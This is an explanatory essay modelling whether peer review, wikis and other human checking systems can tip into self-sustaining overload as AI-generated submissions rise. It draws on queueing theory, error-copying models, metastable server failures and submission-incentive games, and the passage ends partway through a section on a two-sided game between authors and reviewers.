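# Are there tipping thresholds in how much synthetic content human oversight can absorb?

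## What overload is and how a checking system can tip

Wikipedia, scientific journals, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review), open-source software projects and fact-checking organisations all depend on people who check what others submit. An editor looks up an article's sources, a referee works through a proof, and a maintainer tries to reproduce a reported bug. This work takes time and skill, and much of it is unpaid. For most of these institutions' history, submissions took enough effort to produce that checkers could keep up. Generative AI has made it much easier to produce synthetic content (text, code, images or other material made wholly or largely by an AI system), but careful checking still takes human hours. People who supervise AI systems directly face the same imbalance when they check the systems' output.

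Submission volumes are already rising. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 230,322 submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, between January and August 2026. That was 26.8% more than the 181,595 in the same months of 2025. Some of the increase surely has nothing to do with AI, and plenty of synthetic work is sound, but someone still has to look at each submission.

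Much of the worry about synthetic content rests on the idea that trouble begins once plausible claims arrive faster than anyone can verify them. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open what fails, how suddenly, and whether the damage reverses when the volume drops. A system that worsens and recovers gradually needs more staff or fewer submissions, but one that can get stuck in a bad state needs a safety margin, because the easy remedies may have stopped working by the time the trouble is obvious.

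Load is the amount of material arriving for checking per unit of time. Capacity is the most material a system can check, to its own standard, in that time. Saturation is the point at which load reaches capacity, so that some material waits, gets a worse check or gets none. A team that doubles its output by skimming has not doubled its capacity, because the checks no longer meet its standard, but a count of items processed will not show the difference.

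### Four responses to rising load

The mildest response to overload is a gradual loss of quality. Checkers spend a little less time on each item and miss a little more, and the trouble doesn't start at any particular level of load. US patent examiners are a good example, because each promotion cuts the time they get per application by 10 to 15 percent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The office kept issuing patents, but they were probably somewhat worse.

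A kink is a bend in the curve of quality against load. Quality holds up until load reaches some level and then declines. Suppose a team can properly check 100 items a day and approves the rest unchecked. At a load of 100 it checks everything, at 125 a fifth of the material goes unchecked, and at 200 half does. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) builds this rule into its model of peer review, where checking becomes selective once load exceeds capacity. The slope changes abruptly at saturation, but the level of quality doesn't jump. If the team's load falls from 125 back to 100, it checks everything again the next day.

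People often call a kink a tipping point. In the best-known case, Cambridge Judge Business School (2014) announced a "severe mortality tipping point" at 92.5% hospital bed occupancy, based on data from 256 clinical departments in 83 German hospitals and the discharge records of 82,280 high-risk patients. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, in *Stress on the Ward*, attribute it to buffers running out: managers have no further ways to escalate, the slack that absorbs variable demand disappears, and front-line staff under stress begin to ration care and make more errors. This is evidence that serious harm can start well below nominal capacity. But the finding is compatible with mortality falling straight back when occupancy does, so by the definitions used here it is a kink.

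An unbounded backlog builds up when load stays above capacity and the system neither skims items nor turns any away. Each item still gets a full check eventually, but the wait gets longer every day.

A tipping threshold is a level of load at which a small increase moves a system into a much worse state that sustains itself. Such a system is typically bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions and which one it is in depends on its history. It also has hysteresis, meaning that returning the load to its old level does not restore the old state. Scientists disagree about how much of this the term should require. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) favours a loose definition that covers any case where accelerating change, driven by positive feedback, carries a system to a new state. *Integrating tipping point concepts across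 diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence together. The stricter definition suits checking systems better, because an editor or maintainer most needs to know whether cutting the load will repair the damage.

On a plot of quality against load, the gradual case appears as a slope, the kink as a bend, and tipping as a sudden drop. These can be very hard to tell apart when the data are noisy and load only rises. An unbounded backlog shows up in waiting times instead and may not affect quality. Data collected as load falls are more informative. In the gradual and kinked cases, quality returns along the same path. After a backlog, it does so once people have cleared the pile. After tipping, quality follows a different, lower path, and the gap between the two paths is the hysteresis.

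### A queue that can check 100 items a day

Queueing theory can model delay at a single checking desk with a capacity of 100 items a day, where items arrive at random and checks vary randomly in length. An item spends an average of 1/(capacity − load) days in the system, waiting and being checked. The average number of items in the system is that time multiplied by the load. The average time to clear a backlog is the backlog divided by the spare capacity.

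| Load (items a day) | Mean time in system | Mean number in system | Time to clear a backlog of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 | 25 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 | 100 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 | 500 days |
| 101 | grows without end | grows without end | never |

Going from 80 to 99 items a day, a rise of under a quarter, makes the average item take twenty times as long. The system has not tipped, although someone watching the delays from outside might well conclude that it had. At any load below 100, the queue has exactly one long-run pattern of waiting and returns to it from any starting point. At 101, there is no such pattern, and the backlog grows by about one item a day on average. Even that growth is reversible, since a year at that rate adds 365 items, which the desk would clear in less than three weeks if load then dropped to 80.

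The queue at 99 also holds 300 items or more about 5% of the time through chance alone. A sudden tripling of the backlog at a busy desk is therefore weak evidence that load or effort has changed.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that this standard queue is either stable or unstable, and never gets stuck in a bad state while load is below capacity. They suspect this is partly why queueing theorists have said so little about systems that do get stuck. The queue can tip only if feedback is added to it.

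### A stock of errors that copy themselves

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let E be the number of uncorrected errors in some body of work, say an encyclopedia or a code library. It changes each day according to

dE/dt = a + bE − 50E/(100 + E)

Here a is the number of new errors arriving each day. The term bE is copying, as when somebody cites the wrong figure in another article, a programmer reuses a faulty function, or a chatbot picks up an error and a user pastes it back in. The last term is correction. When errors are rare, people find and fix about half of the stock each day. As errors accumulate, the correctors run out of time, and they can never fix more than 50 a day, however large E becomes. They fix 25 a day when the stock is 100 and 45 a day when it is 900.

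With no copying (b = 0), the limit is at a = 50, as expected. With ten new errors a day, the stock settles at 25. With 40 a day it settles at 400, and with 49 a day at 4,900. At 50 or more, it grows forever. The queue behaves the same way, with steep deterioration near the limit, runaway growth beyond it, and full recovery when the inflow comes back down.

If each uncorrected error produces one copy every twenty days (b = 0.05), the limit on new errors drops from 50 a day to about 23. As the stock of uncorrected errors grows, daily corrections level off, while daily copying keeps rising in proportion to the stock. At a stock of about 216, one more error adds as much daily copying as daily correction, and beyond that point each additional error adds more copying than correction. Corrections therefore exceed copies by the most at that stock, by about 23 a day, and the stock can't stabilize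 if new errors arrive any faster. With b = 0.2 the limit would be about 7 a day, and with b = 0.5 no inflow would be safe.

With b still at 0.05 and a = 10, well within the limit, the equation has two balance points. The one at a stock of about 30 is stable, so if the stock is pushed up to 100 or 300, it comes back down. The other, at about 670, is a point of no return. Above it, copying and new errors together add to the stock faster than the correctors can reduce it. The stock then keeps growing, even though the load is the same ten errors a day that the system had been handling without difficulty.

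A temporary surge can also tip the system. Suppose new errors jump from 10 to 60 a day. If the surge lasts ten days, the stock climbs to about 420 and then takes roughly five weeks to fall back to 50. If it lasts sixteen days, the stock passes 670 just before the surge ends and never recovers. It keeps rising, slowly at first and then faster, even though new errors are back to 10 a day. Van Nes and colleagues distinguish these two ways to tip. Conditions can worsen until the good state disappears, as when a rises past 23, or a shock, such as this surge, can push the system out of a good state that still exists. Their example, a model of overgrazing, has much the same structure, with vegetation that grows on its own and animals that can eat only a limited amount.

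The model's endless growth is unrealistic because a finite encyclopedia can hold only so many errors. If copying slows as the stock of errors grows and stops at 10,000, the model gains a second stable level near 9,100, and the point of no return moves to about 730. The system is then bistable, meaning that at ten new errors a day the stock can rest at 30 or 9,100, depending only on its history. It also has strong hysteresis, since stopping new errors completely would lower the high level only to about 8,900. To escape that level, the correctors would have to raise their limit from 50 corrections a day to roughly 138, slow the copying, or clear a large part of the stock at once.

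Of the cases worked so far, only the version with copying tips. The queue at 101 and the error stock without copying both keep growing under excess load, but recover when the excess ends. Copying lets existing errors create new ones, which can keep the load too high even after the original excess ends. Whether any real checking system has a b large enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an encyclopedia and false posts on social media.

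### Systems that do get stuck

The clearest real cases come from computer servers, which can tip without self-copying errors. When a request goes unanswered for too long, the client program sends it again. In an example from Alvaro and colleagues, a server that can handle 10 requests a second receives 9.5. A client waits nine seconds for a reply and retries up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue is still full. An ordinary queue with the same spare capacity would clear a backlog of 100 requests in about 200 seconds. Retries keep this one full, and limiting arrivals to 8 a second lets it recover quickly.

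Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, run a similar simulation, with a capacity of 35 requests per time step and a normal load of 30. The server recovers from a modest surge and does more useful work while it lasts. A bigger surge leaves a backlog that keeps growing after the surge has ended. They blame retries as well as volume, because retries add to the load and use up capacity on requests the server has already dealt with. One cure they propose, serving original requests before repeats, needs no extra capacity. People create similar repeats when they send a rejected paper straight to the next journal, or file the same bug report again because nobody replied.

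Engineers call such episodes metastable failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises a survey of 22 of them at 11 organisations. The survey found that retries were the most common reason the failures persisted, and that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable failures. The paper gives the example of a service that can handle about 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. Once every query is repeated, demand rises to 560, and removing the original trigger does not end the overload.

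A queue can also tip when waiting makes each item harder to deal with. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (Selen, Adan and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of intensive care in which patients who waited more than six hours for a bed stayed a full day longer on average. The paper models a 15-bed unit whose load would be 70% of capacity if no patient waited and 98% if every patient did. On average, about 34.5 patients are present or waiting, compared with 10.8 without the slowdown. The unit drifts between a quiet regime and a congested one. These become sharply distinct, each a state the unit tends to settle around, when the load would exceed capacity if every patient were delayed and something else, such as a full waiting room or people giving up, stops the queue from growing for ever. If the slowdown is weaker than that, it makes congestion longer and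 worse, but the quiet regime always returns. Feedback therefore causes this kind of tipping only if it is strong enough to hold load above capacity.

The closest analogue to the error-stock model comes from epidemiology, where infections cause more infections and contact tracers can follow only so many cases a day. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modelled a country of Germany's size and added a burst of 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week, roughly as if holidaymakers were coming home. The outbreak subsided when tracers could keep up with 718 observed cases a day, but grew out of control when their limit was 470. Bursts that the tracers could absorb singly also overwhelmed them when repeated, because case numbers had not come down in between. This happened on the second burst when they came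 every six weeks, and on the third when they came every three months.

Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021) simulated epidemics with and without testing in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*. Without testing, the share of people eventually infected rises smoothly as the disease becomes more contagious. Testing with a daily cap suppresses outbreaks that would otherwise have spread, until a slightly more contagious disease overwhelms it and infects about half the population instead of almost nobody. Testing therefore makes the system safer over most of its range but makes the eventual failure more abrupt. They found a pattern consistent with this in Italy's second wave of COVID-19, where faster-than-exponential growth coincided with a rising share of positive tests. They concede that the effect is hard to see in practice, because by then there are too few tests to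 measure the spread.

### What would count as evidence of tipping

Abrams and colleagues suggest asking which feedback drives a supposed tipping point, what evidence there is of a threshold, how persistent the change is, and who gains and loses. They also give a numerical standard for the feedback. One unit of change must produce at least one further unit after going round the loop. If it produces only half a unit, the effects shrink each round and add up to a finite total. A claim that overload "feeds on itself" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how strong the feedback is.

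Of the signs that a system has tipped, persistence is the hardest for other causes to produce. The test is to bring load back to its old level, wait as long as an ordinary backlog would need to clear, and see whether the old state returns. That wait can be long, since a desk running at 99% of capacity needs more than a year to work off 500 items even with no feedback. The test also requires that capacity hasn't changed for some outside reason. A lasting decline may be a sign of hysteresis if staff quit because of the surge, but not if a funder happened to cut half the staff during it.

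When nobody can lower the load on purpose, comparisons can serve as evidence instead. If two similar projects had the same load and staff but only one was swamped, that would suggest bistability, particularly if a past surge explained the difference. So would a system that recovers from small surges but never from a slightly larger one. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, a practical guide for ecologists, treats evidence of alternative states and hysteresis as a prerequisite for looking for warning signs.

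The warning signs are of limited help. A system close to losing its good state recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the error-stock model with b = 0.05, most of a small disturbance fades in about four days when a = 10 and in about 55 days when a = 23. But the ordinary queue, which cannot tip, also recovers more slowly near saturation. A sudden surge can also tip a system that had seemed to be recovering quickly from small disturbances.

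Ecologists have argued about tipping points for decades, with better data than most websites have, and their disagreements are a reason for caution about claiming one in a checking system. Shallow lakes are the textbook case. van Nes and colleagues describe Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which turned from clear to murky in the late 1960s after years of rising nutrients and proved very hard to restore. Yet Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, reject alternative equilibria, the idea that a lake can settle into either of two stable states under the same conditions, as an explanation for the long-term records they examined. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* notes that many single studies report thresholds while a synthesis across studies did not find them. It attributes the conflict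 partly to differences of scale and method, and partly to whether researchers look for patterns or for mechanisms. Wikis and journals have shorter records, and their rules change every few months, so a rising backlog is a reason to look for a tipping point but isn't enough to show that there is one.

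## How noisy review attracts more submissions

Journals rely on authors to do some of their filtering. Most researchers have a rough idea of how good their paper is, and many never send it to a leading journal because they expect a rejection. This self-screening spares reviewers a lot of work, but it depends on reviewers being able to tell strong papers from weak ones. If their judgments become more random, a weak paper has a better chance of being accepted, and more authors will think theirs is worth submitting.

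Overload in peer review could therefore cause further overload even without copied errors or automatic retries. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, describe a loop in which extra submissions strain reviewers, strained reviewers make more random errors, and those errors attract more submissions. Any such loop makes overload worse, but it tips the system only if each extra submission leads to at least one more.

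### The decision to submit

Bergstrom and Gross adapt a model of grant competitions from Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*. An elite journal has room for a fraction k of all the manuscripts a field produces, and a mega-journal publishes the rest. Each author has one manuscript. Its true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nobody observes it directly. The author sees a private signal equal to the true quality plus a random error. Reviewers give a score equal to the true quality plus a different random error, whose standard deviation is the review noise. An author loses c by submitting, including the delay in publishing elsewhere, and gains v if the manuscript is accepted. Only the ratio v/c affects the decision to submit.

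The journal accepts every paper that scores above a bar. Two conditions settle who submits and where the bar lies:

- The marginal author, who has the weakest private signal of all those who submit, has an acceptance chance of exactly c/v. Anyone with a worse chance would lose by submitting.
- Accepted papers exactly fill the journal. If a(q) is the acceptance chance of an author at percentile q of the private signals, and q̂ is the marginal author's percentile, the integral of a(q) from q̂ to 1 equals k.

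The load is 1 − q̂, the share of authors who submit. In the main example k = 0.2, v/c = 5, and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the spread in quality itself. Authors therefore submit if they have at least a 20% chance. Solving the two conditions numerically gives these results:

| Case | Load | Journal's acceptance rate | Authors' costs as a share of their rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
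| Main example | 0.55 | 37% | 55% |
| Review noise doubled | 0.66 | 31% | 66% |
| v/c doubled | 0.74 | 27% | 37% |

Doubling the noise brings in about a fifth more papers, and doubling v/c brings in about a third more. A higher v/c makes submitting worthwhile at a lower chance of acceptance. The effect of noise is less obvious, because noise hurts strong papers as well as helping weak ones. Suppose the same authors kept submitting and the journal set its bar so that the marginal author still had a 20% chance of acceptance. Stronger authors would be accepted less often than before, because acceptance would depend less on merit, and the journal would have empty slots. It would have to lower the bar to fill them, which would raise the marginal author's chance above 20% and make submitting worthwhile for slightly weaker authors.

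The extra papers take up reviewers' time, but they don't necessarily harm readers. If reviewers judge papers better than authors do, a journal should benefit from having more submissions to choose from. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which more submissions improve a journal up to a critical saturation level and make it worse after that, though such a peak need not be a tipping threshold.

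Some real-world evidence suggests that noise attracts applicants. The European Research Council, which funds research across the EU, changed its budget rule after 2014 so that each panel competed for money with all the others, not only those in its own broad domain. Adda and Ottaviani estimated how noisy review was in each field from reviewers' grades at the Research Council of Norway. After the reform, one standard deviation more noise in a field was associated with a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations in applications. The effect may be smaller at a journal. In their model, noise attracts more applicants when the number of awards grows with the number of applications. The council gave more money to panels that attracted more applications, whereas a journal with fixed slots accepts no more papers when submissions rise.

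### Letting noise depend on load

So far the noise in review has been held fixed, so there is no feedback loop. Bergstrom and Gross add one by letting noise rise with reviewing load. Editors tend to ask the best reviewers first, so when submissions increase they must either give those reviewers more work or ask weaker ones.

How much this matters depends on how steeply noise rises. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, uses noise equal to 0.25 plus the square root of the load in its calculations about editors' rejections. With that formula the main example barely changes, because a load of about 0.54 produces noise of 0.99. Doubling v/c then raises the load to 0.77, compared with 0.74 when noise stays fixed, so the loop makes the increase about 15% bigger. Near the starting point, each extra submission attracts roughly a tenth of another,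 far short of the one full submission required for tipping.

The loop also slows recovery from a temporary surge in submissions. The surge makes reviews noisier, and the noise keeps some of the extra authors submitting after the original cause has gone. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one possible reason why reviewers' behaviour reportedly hasn't returned to normal since the COVID-19 pandemic. With the square-root formula, though, the effect would be slight. If load were ten percentage points too high in one round, it would be about one point too high in the next and a tenth of a point too high after that. A lasting change would need noise that rises much more steeply with load, or a different cause, such as reviewers permanently changing how they spend their time.

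In a footnote to the 2025 version, Bergstrom and Gross accept that the loop could in principle continue until every author submits every manuscript. They think this unlikely under reasonable settings, and point out that it hasn't happened so far. They told the University of Washington's news service that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse". The loop can also run in reverse, with better reviews discouraging submissions that are unlikely to succeed and so leaving reviewers more time for each paper.

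In the main example, a 1% rise in noise brings in about 0.25% more submissions. For the feedback between noise and submissions to sustain itself, a 1% rise in load would have to make reviews more than 4% noisier, but under the square-root formula it makes them less than 0.4% noisier.

In this model, nobody submits if their chance of acceptance is below c/v, so submissions can never exceed the number of slots multiplied by v/c. In the main example, that limit is the whole field, which is less than twice the original load.

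By the same reasoning, if a field produces twice as many manuscripts of the same average quality, while the journal's slots and v/c stay the same, submissions to the elite journal rise by only about 13%, because tougher competition deters a larger share of authors. Cheap writing tools may therefore do more damage by lowering the cost of each submission than by increasing the number of manuscripts. But this result assumes that authors notice how much harder it has become to get in and can judge their own manuscripts, including synthetic ones, so it doesn't apply to someone who submits fifty generated papers without reading them.

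Adda and Ottaviani identify a different route to tipping. They prove that with a fixed number of awards there is a single, stable equilibrium. If a funder instead accepts a fixed share of applications, each new applicant adds to the number of awards, and more than one equilibrium becomes possible. This requires a range in which high quality becomes rare more slowly than it would under an exponential curve, so that new applicants are not much worse than the existing ones. A bell curve has no such range. A conference that accepts a steady share of its submissions is closer to this case than a journal with a page limit.

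### How steeply does noise rise?

In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) assume that review noise is proportional to the share of submissions that reviewers have to read, raised to a power β, which sets how strongly load affects noise. In their model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a venue accepts the 10% of papers with the highest scores. A moderate increase in noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 14%, and doubling the noise lowers it by 22%.

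Those losses follow from the noise, whatever caused it. The exponent β determines how much extra load would cause that noise, and Tang and colleagues set it to 8 in their main results. The table compares this with 1, which makes noise proportional to load, and 0.06, their estimate from real review scores. The last column applies each value to the submission model above, starting from the model's main example.

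| β | Fall in noise if reviewers read 10% fewer papers | Rise in load that doubles noise | Further submissions that each extra one brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 9% | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.6% | about 100,000-fold | 0.015 |

With an exponent of 8, the submission model has a tipping point. If noise is 1 at the main example's load of 0.55, the equations have two stable solutions, at loads of about 0.44 and 0.98, and 0.55 is the threshold between them. A small increase in load from that threshold would end with nearly everyone submitting and reviews more than a hundred times as noisy, making them effectively random. With an exponent of 0.06, the feedback loop is too weak to have a noticeable effect.

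In the paper's supplement, Tang and colleagues call the value of 8 "illustrative" and say it makes the mechanism easier to see. The estimate of 0.06 comes from about 35,000 submissions between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes its review scores public. Tang and colleagues measured how much reviewers of the same paper disagreed, used this to estimate the likely error in the average score, and compared years with different numbers of submissions. They excluded 2020 as an outlier, but including it hardly changes the estimate.

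They describe 0.06 as a lower bound, partly because ICLR went from 3.0 to 4.1 reviews per paper, which makes the average score more reliable even if each reviewer gets worse. But that doesn't explain much of the gap. The typical disagreement between individual reviewers, which doesn't shrink when a paper gets more reviews, rose from 0.096 to 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1 while submissions grew more than twentyfold. Fitting the same curve to those figures gives an exponent of about 0.11.

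The more serious problem is that a growing conference also recruits more reviewers, so submissions are a poor measure of each reviewer's load. This also limits the conclusions we can draw from repeated-review experiments at NeurIPS, a similar conference, where reviewers disagreed no more after submissions had grown fivefold. The exponent for a fixed group of reviewers could be well above 0.1. But the submission model would tip only if the exponent were about forty times as high, and nothing in the ICLR data suggests one that large.

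The exponent also determines whether the paper's remedy would work. Tang and colleagues propose a voluntary lottery, more as a thought experiment than as a policy. Authors who enter accept a small chance that the venue will reject their paper at random before review. Reviewers then have fewer papers to read and make fewer errors on the rest. The lottery works best if authors with weak papers enter and those with strong ones don't, since a weak paper takes up reviewers' time but was unlikely to get in anyway.

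Purely selfish authors would hardly ever volunteer. Authors who also care about the quality of the published literature might, if they know that their paper is weak. In simulations with a 5% chance of random rejection, authors who gave equal weight to publishing and to the quality of the literature volunteered if their paper's quality was below 0.46 in a group of 100, and below 0.31 in a group of 500. The gain in published quality was about half as large in the bigger group, because each author's decision affected the total less.

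Those results all use an exponent of 8, at which removing a tenth of the papers eliminates more than half the noise. At ICLR's estimated noise level, a compulsory lottery that rejected 10% of papers would need an exponent of about 1 to help at a venue that accepts 10% of submissions, and above 20 at one that accepts 20%. The lottery looks better where reviews are much noisier. At the noise level that Tang and colleagues use in their main examples, more than four times ICLR's, an exponent of 0.12 is enough. They also found that a journal that could set the odds itself would have a perverse incentive to give up on careful reviewing and randomly reject about 45% of papers instead.

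### Rejected papers come back

A rejected paper usually goes to another journal, where new reviewers assess it afresh. Bergstrom and Gross extend their model to several equally good journals and find that adding journals increases the total load, especially when reviews are noisy. Authors learn less from a noisy rejection, so they have more reason to try again. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can submit to as many journals as they like. Only the best papers are then submitted, and all of them are eventually accepted, so the reviewers' many rejections serve only to discourage everyone else from submitting.

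In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this recycling with language-model agents that choose topics, submit papers, review each other's work and apply for funding over ten years. They ran four versions of a community that began with about 300 researchers. By the tenth year, annual submissions were 193 with neither population growth nor resubmission, 364 with growth alone, 489 with resubmission alone and 867 with both. In the last case, 61% of submissions were papers that reviewers had already rejected.

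The difference in workload was much larger. Growth alone left workload almost unchanged, at 2.07 reviews per active reviewer compared with 2.25 in the basic version, because the newcomers also reviewed. Resubmission alone raised it to 6.64. By this measure, AI tools that help existing researchers write more papers resemble resubmission more than population growth, since they add manuscripts without adding reviewers.

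Reviews per active researcher rise partly because fewer researchers remain active. Resubmitting costs the simulated researchers money, and those who run out become inactive. Jin and colleagues ran another pair of simulations with 1,202 researchers, in which they could also count reviews per original researcher. In the tenth year, that figure was 3.05 with resubmission and 1.34 without it, so the effect doesn't depend on researchers becoming inactive. With resubmission, annual reviews peaked at 5,904 in the sixth year and fell to 3,660 by the tenth.

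Stricter journals led to more resubmissions of rejected papers. Annual submissions grew by 358% when the acceptance rate fell from 28% to 20.3% over the decade, as it did at one language-technology conference, compared with 282% when the rate stayed at 30%. The number of new papers was nearly the same in both cases. A venue that responds to overload by accepting a smaller share of papers may therefore send much of the work back to the same reviewers a year later.

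These simulations are weak evidence about the size of the effect, since each condition was run only once. They also can't test the feedback loop between load and noise, because the artificial reviewers score a title and abstract and do not tire. They do show how much work repeated attempts can create even if review quality never falls.

Editors can save some of that work through desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without outside review. In Bergstrom and Gross's one-journal model, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers if the editor's first impression is reasonably accurate. But journals in the same field share reviewers. Each journal gets the full benefit of an extra review and bears only part of the harm from tiring out the reviewer, so all of them send out too many papers. Journals could also pass their reviews on with a rejected paper, so that the next journal doesn't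 have to start again. Paying reviewers would weaken the loop between submissions and noise if it let a journal hire more good reviewers when submissions rose and so keep noise from rising too.

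## When careful research and careful review stop paying

Reviewers' random errors drive the feedback loop in the previous section. Reviewers who are short of time may also turn to proxy evaluation, judging papers by easily spotted signs of quality, such as polish or a standard set of experiments, instead of checking the claims. If enough reviewers do this, authors have less reason to put effort into the parts of a paper that only a careful reader would notice.

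Three models from 2026 deal with this kind of problem. Each has a threshold, but only one is a tipping threshold by the definitions used here. It is in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), which models authors and reviewers who drift towards whatever is rewarded. You et al. (2026) derive what they call a phase transition in peer review, but in their model quality declines continuously and recovers when the pressure falls. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) asks what happens when an editor can no longer tell strong researchers from weak ones. The threshold in that model is a turning point, past which cheaper research no longer adds to verified knowledge and may reduce it.

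### Checking a shrinking share of the claims

You et al. measure overload by verification pressure, Λ, which is the number of claims arriving times the burden of checking one, divided by reviewers' capacity. The burden of a check is the effort it takes divided by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking a proof might take 100 hours and settle the matter, for a burden of 100. Rerunning a simulation might take only 20 hours but have a decisiveness of 0.1, for a burden of 200. A field can therefore be overloaded even if each check takes little time.

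At Λ = 1 the system is saturated. Beyond that, reviewers check a share q = 1/Λ of the claims and use proxies for the rest. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Here r is the variance of the errors in proxy evaluation divided by the variance in papers' true value. At r = 1, the errors are as large as the real differences between papers, and the formula gives the third column of this table:

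| Pressure Λ | Share checked q | Correlation ρ | ρ if each paper is either checked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last column is there because the formula doesn't quite match the model's description. You et al. assume that reviewers check some papers and judge others by proxies, but their formula gives every paper a blend of the two, which shrinks the proxy errors. If each paper gets only one treatment, (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)² and the correlation starts to fall with a kink at Λ = 1. In the published formula, it falls so gradually at first that a 10% overload lowers it by less than half a percent. The correlation doesn't jump in either version, and at r = 1 it never falls below 0.71, because proxies still carry some information.

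The decline is also reversible, because the share of claims checked depends only on the current pressure. Physicists call some continuous changes "phase transitions", so the name is defensible, but it shouldn't suggest that the damage would persist after the pressure falls.

Quality can also fall without any extra load. You et al. argue that papers in a mature field tend to differ less in true value, which raises r. To keep the correlation at 0.9, reviewers would have to check 52% of claims at r = 1 and 76% at r = 4. Overload may also raise r if competition leads authors to try many variants of an experiment and report only the best. You et al. describe a case in which this noise grows exponentially with pressure, though they don't expect it in every field. Quality would then decline much more steeply, but each level of pressure would still correspond to only one level of quality.

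### When effort falls to zero

The same paper has a second result, about authors. An author puts a share e of their effort into careful work and the rest into making the paper look good. The payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)g(1 − e)

where f(e) is the reward for careful work, with diminishing returns, and g is the return to polish when nobody checks. The author shifts effort towards polish until the last bit of careful work earns as much as the same effort spent on polish. Careful effort falls to zero if even the first bit earns no more than polish does, which is the condition (1 − q)g ≥ f′(0).

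As an invented example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so that f′(0) = 2, and let g = 2.5. The author puts all their effort into careful work at Λ = 1, 38% at Λ = 2, 6% at Λ = 4 and none from Λ = 5 upwards. Here too, careful effort declines without a jump, and it returns if the pressure falls. If g were below 2, careful effort would never reach zero, however overloaded the reviewers were.

You et al. call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of imitating good work grow exponentially. That follows from their assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. In their model, AI tools increase g and leave f unchanged, but the same tools can also make experiments cheaper to run and proofs easier to check, which would raise the return to careful work. Which of the two grows faster is an empirical question.

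With r = 0.1 and Λ = 5, no author in the example does any careful work, yet the correlation between scores and true value is still 0.97. You et al. take such cases as a warning that a respected venue can look healthy while its incentives have failed. But the correlation stays high partly because, in the model, authors' effort doesn't affect the quality or number of papers.

Adding such a link can make the model tip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that authors in the example submit more papers as they give up careful work, reaching three times as many when they do none. The base pressure is the level of Λ when everyone works carefully. At a base pressure of 0.9, the system can now settle at Λ = 0.9, with everything checked, or at about 2.06, with half the claims unchecked. If the base rises past 1, pressure jumps to about 2.5 and stays high until the base falls below 0.82.

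### A game with two stable outcomes

Liu and colleagues close the loop by letting authors and reviewers respond to each other. Authors choose between exploratory research, which may produce something valuable but is less certain to win recognition, and acceptance-oriented research, which they design to get through review. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy evaluation. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that rely on proxies. They change over time according to

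dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = m·y(1 − y)(γ + κx)

The last bracket in each equation is the advantage of the worse-sounding option, whose share grows when the bracket is positive. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing, as it is when people learn by imitation. The constant m sets how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration below |
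|---|---|---|
| α | Authors' gain from acceptance-oriented research if all review is careful | −0.2 |
| β | How much that gain rises if all reviewers use proxies | 0.6 |
| γ | Reviewers' gain from using proxies if all research is exploratory | −0.2 |
| κ | How much that gain rises if all research is acceptance-oriented | 0.5 |

An author's gain is the difference in acceptance chances, times the value of being accepted, plus any savings in producing the paper. A reviewer's gain is the time saved by not checking, minus whatever the reviewer loses by judging less accurately. The time saved grows with the reviewer's load, so κ is positive if acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, or papers that take longer to check.

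The game is bistable when α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ. Researchers must do better by exploring when review is careful, and worse when review relies on proxies. Reviewers must do better by reviewing carefully when research is exploratory, and worse when it isn't. Each side's choice therefore has to change the other's payoffs enough to reverse the other's preference.

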